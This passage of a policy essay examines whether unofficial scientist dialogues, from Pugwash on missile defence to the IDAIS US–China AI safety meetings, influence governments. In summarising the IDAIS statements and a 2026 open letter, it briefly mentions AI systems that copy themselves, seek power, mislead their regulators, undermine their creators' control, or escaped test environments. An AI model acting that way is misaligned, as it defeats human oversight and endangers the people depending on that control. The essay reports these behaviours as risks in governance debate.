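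In Adler's account, the American government first adopted the experts' ideas as the basis for negotiations. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the 1972 treaty. The experts did not have to agree on everything; Adler describes them as several factions with enough common ground to oppose rival schools of thought. This is encouraging for AI scientists, who also disagree about a lot. But Adler's account also suggests that American officials learned about the dangers of missile defence mainly from other Americans.

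Pugwash carried the argument to Moscow. Rani examines each step of that process in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, relying heavily on Matthew Evangelista's research. The evidence is strongest for the claim that American scientists changed their Soviet colleagues' minds. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two American scientists who met him both before and after this change attributed it to those meetings.

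Soviet scientists remembered the process similarly. According to *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today, a group within the Soviet Academy of Sciences wrote to the Federation of American Scientists in the 1980s. The group credited American physicists with helping to persuade leading Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s that missile defence was futile and would lead to an arms race. This supports the Americans' account, since people can be reluctant to admit that they learned something from a rival.

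The large conferences probably could not have done this alone. Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, emphasises a smaller US–Soviet study group that participants first proposed at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. The group gave people who had met through Pugwash time to argue. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led the American side from 1962 until the project ended in 1975.

Rani thinks the Pugwash conferences probably influenced Soviet scientists' views, because Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy when the conferences began. Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash came to oppose missile defence by thinking about it and reading American arguments. But they were unusually independent-minded, and most American writing discussed American interests. At a meeting, an American could explain why limits would also be good for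 the Soviet Union, then answer objections.

It is harder to trace how ideas passed from the scientists to the leadership. Soviet Pugwash participants had personal and institutional ties to the small group that made the decisions, including Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the prime minister, but there is very little direct evidence of what they told these leaders. The secrecy of Soviet policymaking could explain this gap, but historians still have to rely on indirect evidence.

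Some of these signs directly concern government attention. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against them. Their disagreement caught the attention of political leaders. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the bilateral study group that December. Evangelista also suggests that a KGB agent who attended Pugwash could have reported to the top leadership. The government was watching partly because it had hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, so the scientists did not have to seek its attention.

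The Soviet leaders were already interested in missile defence, though, because they were building it. If the scientists had an effect, it was to make leaders see missile defence as a possible danger as well as a source of protection. This may be the most useful parallel with AI. Governments are already interested in AI as a source of wealth and military power, and the difficult task is to make them consider that it could also cause a catastrophe.

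Soviet officials eventually used the American argument, in public and in private talks with the Americans. That shows they understood it, but they might have repeated it only to signal that they were willing to negotiate. They would also have heard it from American officials even if no scientist had mentioned it.

Other motives could explain the Soviet decision. Brezhnev and the prime minister wanted an arms control agreement of some kind, and Soviet advisers may have concluded that missile defence wouldn't work. If so, the leadership gave up little by signing the treaty, and the scientists' warning was unnecessary. Evangelista thinks Soviet leaders still had hopes for the technology, in which case the warning was crucial. Rani considers the two explanations about equally likely.

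Rani nevertheless calls the treaty a "big win" for Track 2 diplomacy. One reader objected that if leaders were already inclined to agree, Pugwash may have made agreement more likely without being decisive. That is fair, but even a moderate chance of having tipped the decision would be impressive for a series of meetings among scientists. The bigger problem is the treaty's limited effect. Rani thinks it improved relations between the superpowers but did little directly to slow the arms race, since the Soviet stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972.

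Other assessments are more favourable. Kubbig credits the Americans in the two groups with radically changing Moscow's position on missile defence. The historian Paul Rubinson reviewed the literature and found relatively strong evidence that Pugwash played an important role in both treaties, according to a summary on the EA Forum. These assessments are not fully independent, because the literature on Pugwash is small and later writers rely on much of the same evidence.

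### Why a closed state listened

Foreign scientists influenced the Soviet government even though it controlled who travelled abroad, punished dissent and kept military policy secret. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* uses Russian archives and interviews to study how networks of scientists and activists had this influence.

Evangelista argues that centralisation made the Soviet system hard to enter, but also let an idea with the general secretary's support prevail even over the military and the arms industry. Pugwash could reach the leadership because its Soviet participants were prestigious scientists whose superiors knew the leaders.

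The end of Soviet rule provides a rough test of the theory. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) found that after 1989 activists had more freedom to promote their ideas but became less effective at getting the government to adopt them. The theory predicts this, since power had spread to more people who could block a proposal. But so much else changed in those years, including the collapse of the state itself, that the comparison can't isolate the effect of centralisation.

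Soviet moderates also depended on foreign colleagues for even basic data on the balance of military forces, because their own government kept it secret. When Mikhail Gorbachev allowed more open debate in the 1980s, reformers could use this data to argue against hardliners.

Missile defence became an issue again in the 1980s, when President Reagan announced a programme to build it. A committee of Soviet scientists led several studies that advised against copying the American programme and recommended cheaper countermeasures, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. Some of these scientists had close contact with American colleagues, so the episode fits Evangelista's account.

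The Soviet preference for cheap countermeasures also fits an economic explanation, since a government short of money has good reason to prefer them whatever foreign physicists think. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have produced dozens of complex models of how ideas influenced Soviet policy but only a few simple accounts of the country's economic constraints. They cite Evangelista's book as part of the literature on ideas. Ideas may still have mattered, because someone had to show the leadership that a cheaper response would work.

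Evangelista's theory implies that dialogues should have less effect in Washington than in Moscow. American scientists can easily publish an article or testify to Congress, but so can their opponents, and the Senate or the Pentagon may still block an idea the president likes. During parts of the Cold War, American scientists knew more about the dangers than their Soviet colleagues but had less access to people in power. One Reagan administration official dismissed Pugwash officials as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse".

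American attention to an argument can also fade. American experts first made the case for the ABM Treaty, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002. Kubbig had warned in 1996 that the Clinton administration and Congress were already endangering the treaty.

### Does the Soviet experience apply to China?

The Chinese party-state was built on the Soviet model, with a Politburo and a general secretary, and power has become more centralised under Xi Jinping. Founders Pledge therefore suggests that ideas might gain influence in Beijing as they did in Moscow. If Xi became convinced that advanced AI could escape human control, ministries and companies would find it hard to ignore him.

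Pugwash had an important advantage over AI dialogues because a Soviet scientist in 1957 had almost no other way to hear an American's views on nuclear strategy. Chinese and American experts now have dozens of unofficial dialogues, and a Chinese official can ask staff to read published research on AI safety. Another meeting may still make a warning more convincing, but it is less likely to be the only source of that warning.

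The scientists at Pugwash were also asking for less than scientists who want limits on AI today. Soviet leaders may already have suspected that missile defence was an expensive failure, in which case limiting it would have been a small sacrifice. Few people in Beijing or Washington see AI as a failure. A scientist who asks Xi to slow or restrict advanced AI is asking him to give up something he wants and to trust that the Americans will do the same.

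The participants' access to leaders is also uncertain. The Chinese participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety have included Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu. Their eminence is similar to that of the Soviet academicians at Pugwash, but it doesn't show that they can reach Xi. Rani cautions that the ABM case is weak evidence about dialogues whose participants have much worse access.

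Kubbig made a similar comparison with China in 1996, when Jiang Zemin led the party, and saw striking parallels with US–Soviet relations in the early 1960s. Kubbig thought the Chinese foreign ministry was probably the best place to start. The main obstacle was finding common political interests. Identifying shared interests was one of three conditions to which Kubbig attributes Pugwash's success. The other two were that scientists raised an important subject at the right time and that they built lasting networks.

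Catastrophic AI risk could meet the last condition, since neither government would benefit from AI that nobody can control. Building lasting networks may be harder. The head of the Soviet delegation changed his mind in 1964, and the ABM Treaty followed eight years later. If a dialogue on AI took eight years to influence policy, its warnings might come long after the models they concerned had become obsolete.

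### Who gets the credit

Organisations that run dialogues have an interest in claiming success. *What is Pugwash?*, a page by the Pugwash movement's youth branch, ISYP, describes the early conferences as formative in five treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. That convention was signed more than thirty years after those conferences and has many possible causes. In their book on Pugwash, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) claim less, contrasting the movement's "modest impact on world politics" with its considerable reputation.

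Outsiders can't easily check such claims. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of the conferences and the organisation's complicated structure among the obstacles to research. Historians of Pugwash therefore depend on what participants chose to write down or could remember.

Founders Pledge acknowledges that self-promotion also makes some claims about other dialogues hard to evaluate. Supporters credit Herbert Kelman's Israeli–Palestinian workshops with leading to the Oslo Accords, and US–Iran dialogues with leading to the 2015 nuclear deal. In both cases governments had compelling reasons of their own to negotiate, so an agreement that followed unofficial talks is only weak evidence that the talks caused it.

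Henry Kissinger's experience with Pugwash is a good story but weak evidence of what unofficial dialogues achieved. He attended several Pugwash meetings in the 1960s as a private citizen, and by 1966 he had noticed that Soviet attitudes towards China were getting worse. He was invited to Prague through Pugwash, and there in 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, who had ties to both Pugwash and Czech intelligence, surprised him by explaining that the Soviets feared an American rapprochement with China.

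Two years later Kissinger became President Nixon's national security adviser, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. Kissinger then pursued "triangular diplomacy", in which the United States improved relations with China partly to gain leverage over the Soviet Union. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that Pugwash gave Kissinger contacts and the idea for this policy.

Founders Pledge, which retells the story, doubts that Pugwash made the difference. Kissinger had studied the European balance of power and might have thought of the strategy himself. The meetings probably made him notice the split earlier, which is a kind of success if the aim is to raise attention. But the 1969 border fighting between the two communist powers would have alerted any national security adviser to the split, and could have made the strategy obvious too, so the head start may not have changed American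 policy.

### Studies of other dialogues

Cases like these are famous because something important followed. A better estimate of what unofficial dialogues achieve would also include those that led nowhere. Tobias Böhmelt, a political scientist, made one of the few attempts at this in a statistical study of many mediated conflicts. Böhmelt compared mediation by officials, by unofficial actors and by combinations of the two.

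Official mediation generally worked better than unofficial mediation, which Böhmelt attributes to officials' greater leverage and resources. Combining official and unofficial mediation was about 1.2 times as effective as official mediation alone. In a hypothetical case where official mediation succeeded in 40 of 100 conflicts, combined mediation would succeed in 48.

The unofficial talks may not have caused that difference. Governments that are ready to compromise may be more willing to allow unofficial contacts, and that readiness could also explain the success. Böhmelt used a statistical correction because mediated conflicts are not a random sample of all conflicts, but it does not necessarily account for why some mediated conflicts also attract unofficial mediators. For reasons like this, Founders Pledge regards the result as weak evidence. The result also has limited relevance to salience,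 as does the research on transfer in peace processes.

Research on the Middle East suggests a slower effect. Dalia Dassa Kaye, who studied unofficial dialogues there, argued that their main achievement was to create "a vast network of influential policy elites" who were more open to cooperative security. But people who agree to meet an adversary are often already more open to cooperation, and the existence of a network doesn't show how much time ministers spend on the issues its members care about.

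In a 2023 study, Amanda Kerrigan, Lydia Grek and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND examined how unofficial meetings might help the United States and China coexist. They described relations between the two countries as a "spiral of hostility". Officials on each side often believed they had sent a clear message, then assumed bad intentions when the other side reacted badly. The researchers recommended inviting people of equivalent rank from each country.

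When an American scientist warns about loss of control of AI, a Chinese listener may therefore wonder what the Americans hope to gain, even if the scientist thinks the warning is simple and sincere. A dialogue gives the listener a chance to ask. Founders Pledge notes that Chinese participants sometimes overestimate the American executive's power over Congress and the media, a mistake that is easier to correct in conversation than in a published statement.

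The unofficial US–China dialogues on nuclear weapons are a closer precedent than Pugwash, since they involve the same two governments as many AI dialogues. David Santoro reviewed them in 2022 for Pacific Forum, an institute that organises such dialogues. He noted that the Chinese participants shared much less than the Americans did. China has a smaller arsenal and deliberately keeps its strategy ambiguous. Santoro argued that the United States still benefited greatly, because China publishes little about its nuclear forces.

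Santoro also observed that the two countries had no official dialogue on strategic nuclear weapons. By 2022, then, years of unofficial meetings had substituted for regular official talks without leading to them. Lack of attention can hardly be the reason, since both governments take nuclear weapons very seriously.

Founders Pledge advised on a $200,000 grant for later meetings in this series. It cites a Reuters report that Chinese delegates at one of them gave assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. This could be useful information, but Founders Pledge rightly warns against taking it at face value. The delegates didn't speak for the Chinese government, which could easily disown their assurances.

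A military scare in 2020 provides better evidence that unofficial channels can get officials' attention. Parts of the Chinese military apparently believed the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former Defense Department policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials first raised this fear through Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The message reached the department's leaders, who used an official telephone link to reassure the Chinese. General Mark Milley reportedly told his counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack.

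In this case the steps from dialogue to official action are unusually clear, although the account of the early steps comes from one anonymous source. The Chinese officials wanted the Americans to hear the message, people at the American institutions knew whom to tell, and the Defense Department could respond with a phone call. A warning about AI systems that do not yet exist is harder to pass on, because the official who receives it may see no reason to act right away.

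## Do joint statements by AI scientists reach governments?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are mostly public, unlike the private message from the Chinese officials who feared an American attack in 2020. Scientists from China and the West met five times at IDAIS between October 2023 and April 2026, and signed a public consensus statement each time.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of FAR.AI, has run the later ones with a different partner each time. Its co-founder, Fynn Heide, also helped write Guest and colleagues' guide for organisers, which describes such events as a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

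### From Oxford to London

The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI Staff, 2023), one purpose was to "inform intergovernmental processes". The organisers released the dialogue's joint statement just before Britain's AI Safety Summit, when officials were likely to be looking for ideas.

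CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement's text and lists its 19 signatories. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley, a partner in the event.) The signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. They wanted governments to register models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and require independent audits, and companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted "red lines", with the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, but they didn't say where the lines should be.

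They did so in Beijing in March 2024, where the partner was the Beijing Academy of AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction
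- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

The other lines depend on the last one, because a regulator's test of whether a model can copy itself is useless if the model can hide the ability. The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would stay within the lines. They also wanted a country's access to world markets to depend on whether its rules met a common standard, and losing that access would be a severe penalty for a country that refused.

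The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, dealt with enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that national safety authorities report AI incidents to each other and prepare joint emergency plans. Before deploying a powerful model, a developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that it was safe.

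They also proposed early-warning thresholds. For example, if the red line is a model that can copy itself to another computer, the threshold might be a model that can do most of the steps but fails at the last one. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing. Finally, the scientists called for research into how states could check each other's claims, perhaps through devices built into AI chips.

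In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai to discuss deception by AI systems, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute as partners. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that the scientists' earlier statements had described the risks as largely in the future, but in the new one they said some existing systems could already undermine their creators' control and tended to do so. They again asked for safety assurances from developers and for red lines that outsiders could verify, and they added a call for investment in systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI saw the meeting as a sign of growing consensus among experts, but its own chief executive had signed the statement.

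The London dialogue of April 2026 shifted the focus from AI escaping its makers' control to people using AI for attacks. The Safe AI Forum held it at the Royal Society with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The resulting statement appears in English and Chinese in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item from the institute that Zhang founded. The signatories predicted that within a year, criminal groups and individuals with few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

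They proposed that governments test models for dangerous abilities and delay the release of the most dangerous ones, under a legal agreement and not just voluntary promises. They also proposed letting trusted defenders use models early to repair weaknesses before attackers find them, and requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) explains that they still raised loss of control, but mainly as one of the later dangers that the trouble with cyberattacks should warn people about.

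In Beijing the scientists wanted to rule out AI that could carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, in London, they wrote that the best systems could already find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, and that some damage was now likely. Most of the London measures therefore concern who may use a dangerous model and how everyone else can prepare.

This probably makes the London statement easier for officials to act on. Governments already have agencies that protect hospitals and power grids from hackers, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have to give up advanced AI. But an agency that works on hacking may never address loss of control, which was the scientists' main concern in Shanghai.

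### How a statement is made and delivered

The Venice meeting is the best-documented example. IDAIS's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024), the organisers' press release, describes three days at the Casa dei Tre Oci. On the first day the participants discussed early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. They turned these discussions into a statement and signed it. The statement is more than a thousand words long and covers details such as the professional duties of engineers, so the organisers had probably prepared a draft.

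Policymakers and other experts arrived on the second day. The scientists presented the statement to them directly, and together they discussed how countries might cooperate. The organisers published their press release on 16 September, about a week after the meeting ended.

Presenting a statement in person is better than posting it to a ministry. But the only policymaker the organisers name is Mary Robinson, who stopped being president of Ireland in 1997 and signed the statement herself. A former president can lend a statement prestige and telephone people in office, but she can't put it on a government's agenda. The organisers don't report what Robinson or the other policymakers did with the statement afterwards.

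A few signatories worked for a government or close to one. Ong Chen Hui was a senior executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Kwok-Yan Lam ran the country's AI safety institute. Their participation makes Venice look more like a Track 1.5 dialogue than a Track 2 one. Having officials sign a statement is the most direct way to bring it to a government, but Singapore's government hardly needed to be alerted, since the country already had a safety institute.

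In Beijing, the scientists met senior Chinese officials and company heads the day after agreeing on the red lines. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' 2024 announcement, says that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it doesn't name them or mention any promises. Enthusiasm is easy for a host to express, but the announcement does show that some officials heard the proposal, which is the first step on the scale of attention.

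The participants in Shanghai also presented their statement to senior officials. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who signed it, separately met Shanghai's party secretary, who sits on the Politburo, and a vice minister of science. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised loss of control, but the official readouts don't specify which safety risks they discussed.

A message can also change in translation. The English version of the London statement says that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the official Chinese translation says hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is probably a mistake, and none of the proposals depends on it. But much of the value of a joint statement comes from both sides agreeing to the same words, and officials in Washington and Beijing would have read different estimates of the danger.

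### Ya-Qin Zhang's claim

Ya-Qin Zhang makes the most direct claim that governments used the statements. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' account of Venice (2024), he says that many governments, including China's, had used them as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations.

Zhang is one of the conveners, and the organisers published his remark in their own announcement. He didn't name a regulation or an official. But as a Tsinghua professor and former president of Baidu, he may well know what Chinese officials read, and they might have preferred him not to give details. His claim is a lead worth taking seriously, but someone has to check it against the policies.

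ITU, a UN agency, remarked that such statements had informed official negotiations, but it may only be repeating what people close to the dialogues believe about them. Its footnote for this claim cites a 2025 paper on topics for US–China dialogues. The paper's first author, Saad Siddiqui, worked for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice statement.

Other organisations have noticed the joint statements. A World Economic Forum article (2025) on red lines for AI behaviour mentions the Beijing statement as an earlier version of a similar idea. The Forum is not a government body, though it has many contacts in government.

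### China's AI Safety Governance Framework

If Zhang is right, the statements' influence should be visible in Chinese policy. The best place to look is the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024 by TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. The Oxford and Beijing statements came early enough to influence it, but the Venice statement, from the same month, came too late.

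| Idea | Scientists' statements | China's 2024 Framework | Where it was already current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering powerful AI | Oxford and Beijing: register models above a threshold | Register systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a threshold | American reporting rules, October 2023 |
| AI that copies itself | Beijing: a red line | A future risk | Chinese standard, February 2024 |
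| AI that seeks power | Beijing: a red line | A future risk | AI safety research, well before 2023 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Oxford: a danger; Beijing: a red line | A risk, with some countermeasures | Chinese standard, February 2024 |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | Oxford and Beijing | No such target | |

The closest match is that the scientists and the committee both wanted governments to register AI systems that reached a certain threshold. But an American executive order of October 2023 had already required developers to report on models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has a similar threshold. Chinese officials could have taken the idea from either.

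The passage on self-replication looks more distinctive. The committee warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to "seize control from humans", which sounds a lot like the Beijing statement. But China's generative AI standard included self-replication and deception a month before the Beijing dialogue, and the Oxford statement had listed neither. Officials therefore can't have copied these risks from the signed texts, though a participant could have raised them with officials in conversation.

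The committee also treated the danger differently, putting AI that escapes control under "ethical risks", next to discrimination and changes in employment. The technical measures for this category are to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination, and to equip systems in key sectors with emergency controls. None specifically deals with a system that copies itself. The scientists may have supplied some of the vocabulary, but the committee did not adopt their prohibition.

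The Framework does not include the demand that a third of research spending go to safety. Including it would have been the best evidence that officials borrowed from the statement, because two groups are unlikely to arrive at that number separately. The omission is only modest evidence against Zhang's claim, since officials who borrow from a statement will naturally leave out the expensive parts.

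Officials sometimes made a recommendation before the scientists did. In 2024 the committee told developers to keep sensitive information about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of their training data. In 2026 the scientists in London similarly called for filtering dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The scientists may have taken the idea from other researchers, but a reader who saw only the dates could conclude that the Chinese government had influenced the dialogue.

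The committee wrote that the Framework implements the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government announced in October 2023. The scientists were meeting near Oxford that same month, so officials had probably drafted the initiative before the first statement existed. The Framework's introduction doesn't mention the dialogues. Chinese officials might be reluctant to credit a partly foreign group even if it had influenced them, so the omission is weaker evidence against influence than a citation would have been for it.

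The committee revised the Framework in 2025, but similarities between that version and the scientists' statements would be even harder to interpret. By then the scientists had published more statements, and many of the same ideas had appeared in company safety policies and government reports.

Two later developments in China may also echo the Venice statement. The scientists urged states to fund AI safety institutes, and five months later China launched a network as its counterpart to such institutes. The Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing backed the network mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. The scientists also wanted countries to recognise each other's safety rules. In July 2025, an action plan released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai proposed shared platforms for safety tests that several countries would accept. Concordia AI points out that the plan was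 issued in the conference's name, not directly by the central government, and that no public body is responsible for carrying it out.

President Xi Jinping went further in 2026, when he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems. MIRI, an American non-profit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, collects this and similar remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Emergency response was a central theme in Venice, but Chinese officials also use these general phrases when they discuss floods and epidemics, so the overlap does not show that Xi borrowed the language.

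The conveners also have a better way to reach governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarises the science and is part of a series that governments requested at the British summit in 2023. Bengio chairs the report, Russell, Yao and Zhang are among its contributors, and 29 countries nominated representatives to its advisory panel. An official who repeats one of Bengio's warnings could easily have found it in the report rather than in a joint statement. Haas's theory suggests that the report should have more influence than the statements, because governments asked for it.

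### Open letters without a dialogue

Scientists can also warn governments without meeting anyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed it.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded to the letter almost immediately, saying his government was looking at the issue very carefully. In June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. No IDAIS statement has produced such a quick and public reaction from a head of government. But Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of three leading AI companies the week before the letter, so it may have mattered most by giving him a public reason to do something he was already considering.

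The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is more comparable to the Beijing statement. Its organisers released it in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual meetings. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the more than 200 signatories included ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state. They wanted governments to have red lines operating and strongly enforced by the end of 2026. The call itself asks for an international agreement that builds on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments.

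The call doesn't specify what the red lines should be. Transformer refers readers to the earlier list of prohibitions and notes that many people signed both texts, including Zhang and Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. The call relied on some of the same people as the dialogues, though it didn't come out of one. If governments had responded to it, the dialogues might have deserved part of the credit.

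Governments had not adopted the red lines by December 2026, when Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) advised Britain to use its G20 presidency to secure global guardrails against loss of control, and said this would require the support of the United States and China. The British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, had already planned to call for guardrails in July, according to The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026). So a senior minister was paying attention, but governments had still not reached an agreement.

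Agreement gets harder as the text gets more specific. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a 2025 meeting in Athens where participants tried to work out where red lines should go. They came up with seven areas, from weapons and loss of control to human rights and the manipulation of children. The specific proposals attracted "notable support" but not full consensus.

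American opposition is a bigger obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, according to El Cronista's news report *UN*. That same week, experts at a nearby conference asked for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms. The scientists at Oxford had asked for rapid shutdown procedures three years earlier.

Other governments may have different priorities. Before a UN meeting on AI governance in 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop the skills and equipment to use AI) first. They gave safety less prominence, but they don't necessarily disagree with the other groups about the risks.

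In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, signed another open letter. They wanted an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents. Under their proposal, developers would have to isolate new models from outside networks at first. AI systems had escaped from several test environments that year, and the scientists didn't think voluntary commitments were enough.

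The Venice statement had already proposed an international body and a system for reporting incidents. Bengio asked again two years later, so the signatories evidently hadn't got what they wanted. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign the new letter. He blames the incidents mainly on poor engineering, so officials who don't want to act can quote an equally famous scientist.

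On 27 August 2026 a group of technology firms also warned in a letter that AI-enabled cyberattacks would become far more common within months, and asked for defenders to have access to AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing, Tech Giants Warn* reports that the letter mentions hospitals and water treatment plants, two of the examples the scientists used in London. If a government now gives defenders early access to powerful models, it could be acting on advice from the scientists, the companies or its own security agencies.

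### What signatures from rival states add

Experts from rival countries can sign the same open letter without holding a dialogue, although joint signatures are supposed to be the main advantage of a dialogue over a letter. Yi Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the Statement on AI Risk and an earlier letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, according to MIRI's April 2026 edition of *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. He signed both before the first IDAIS meeting, whose statement he also signed.

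A dialogue gives Chinese participants more say over the text than an open letter, which signatories usually have to accept or reject as written. In Beijing and Venice, Chinese scientists could object to a proposal and discuss an alternative, so a Chinese official would find it harder to dismiss the result as a Western document with a few Chinese names added. This probably matters more for detailed demands, such as registration, than for a one-sentence warning that almost anyone could accept.

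American officials could also learn something useful about Beijing from Chinese signatures. Chinese participants generally need permission to attend, so their government presumably tolerates a call for red lines signed by Fu Ying or the head of a state-backed laboratory, although toleration is much less than support.

Chinese scientists' signatures may make a statement more credible in Beijing but less credible in Washington. According to Transformer, the Trump administration complains in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts on AI have been burdensome, culturally biased or "influenced by Chinese companies". The signatories in Beijing included ByteDance's head of research and the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that the American government later put on its export blacklist. An official who already distrusts international rules could cite these names as a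 reason to ignore the statement.

Researchers could help measure whether joint statements get officials' attention by sending officials the same warning about AI, with randomly assigned American, Chinese or mixed signatures, and recording how many ask for a briefing. Random assignment would address the problem that officials who read real statements may already have been interested.

In one experiment with officials, the economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters help cities collect taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. But the letters were cheap, the evidence for them was solid, and a mayor could send them without asking anyone abroad. The mayors also received research findings, not an appeal signed by famous scientists. A statement asking governments to restrict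 AI together would probably change their actions less, although it might still lead some of them to ask for a briefing.

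## What do private briefings and personal ties add?

Officials rarely have time to read a joint statement, even one with eminent signatories. Private dialogues depend less on documents because their participants talk to officials before and after each meeting, and some have known those officials for years.

### How a message travels in private

In May 2024, American experts went to Thailand for a closed dialogue on AI with Chinese counterparts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that they met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging-technology offices beforehand, and planned to meet again to discuss the results. Officials can use such a briefing to explain what they want to learn. They can also ask a participant to suggest an idea to the other side, then raise it in official talks only if the other side responds well. One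 Founders Pledge interviewee called these ideas "trial balloons".

The delegations may also exchange memos, as Brookings and Tsinghua did before the early rounds of their dialogue to explain how each side understood the technology. Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, thought the most valuable memos described how AI systems fail. In Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), he explains that if each country thinks the other is unaware of the dangers, it expects the other to neglect safety and feels pressure to do the same. A competent memo shows that the other side knows the dangers, which weakens the argument for neglecting safety.

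In formal sessions, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the Party line, but they speak more freely at dinner or in the bar. Founders Pledge suggests that people may need to be heard giving the official position, and that others can easily monitor a formal session. Everyone knows that participants report to their governments, but after a private conversation they can choose what to report. A Chinese scientist might therefore admit over dinner to a worry about AI that his government has never expressed.

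After a dialogue, careful organisers ask their own participants what they heard and which claims to doubt. They can then send officials a confidential written summary. This preserves details that people would forget, but officials have many other documents to read.

Former officials can deliver the message more easily. One who took part in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that people who have left government can visit old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer". An official who wouldn't open a readout may listen to a friend whose judgement she trusts, and she can ask questions. But probably nobody records the conversation, so an evaluator can't check what she heard.

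Intelligence reports are another route, and the same participant welcomed them as a fast way to reach the Chinese government. Organisers told Founders Pledge that both sides expect intelligence collection, despite its risks. Observers can learn from how delegates behave as well as from their speeches. If a delegation ignores its own AI safety scientist, for example, her views probably carry little weight at home. Analysts can also compare what participants say with other evidence, such as the movement of computer chips. A warning that passes this check might convince an official who distrusts anecdotes from friends.

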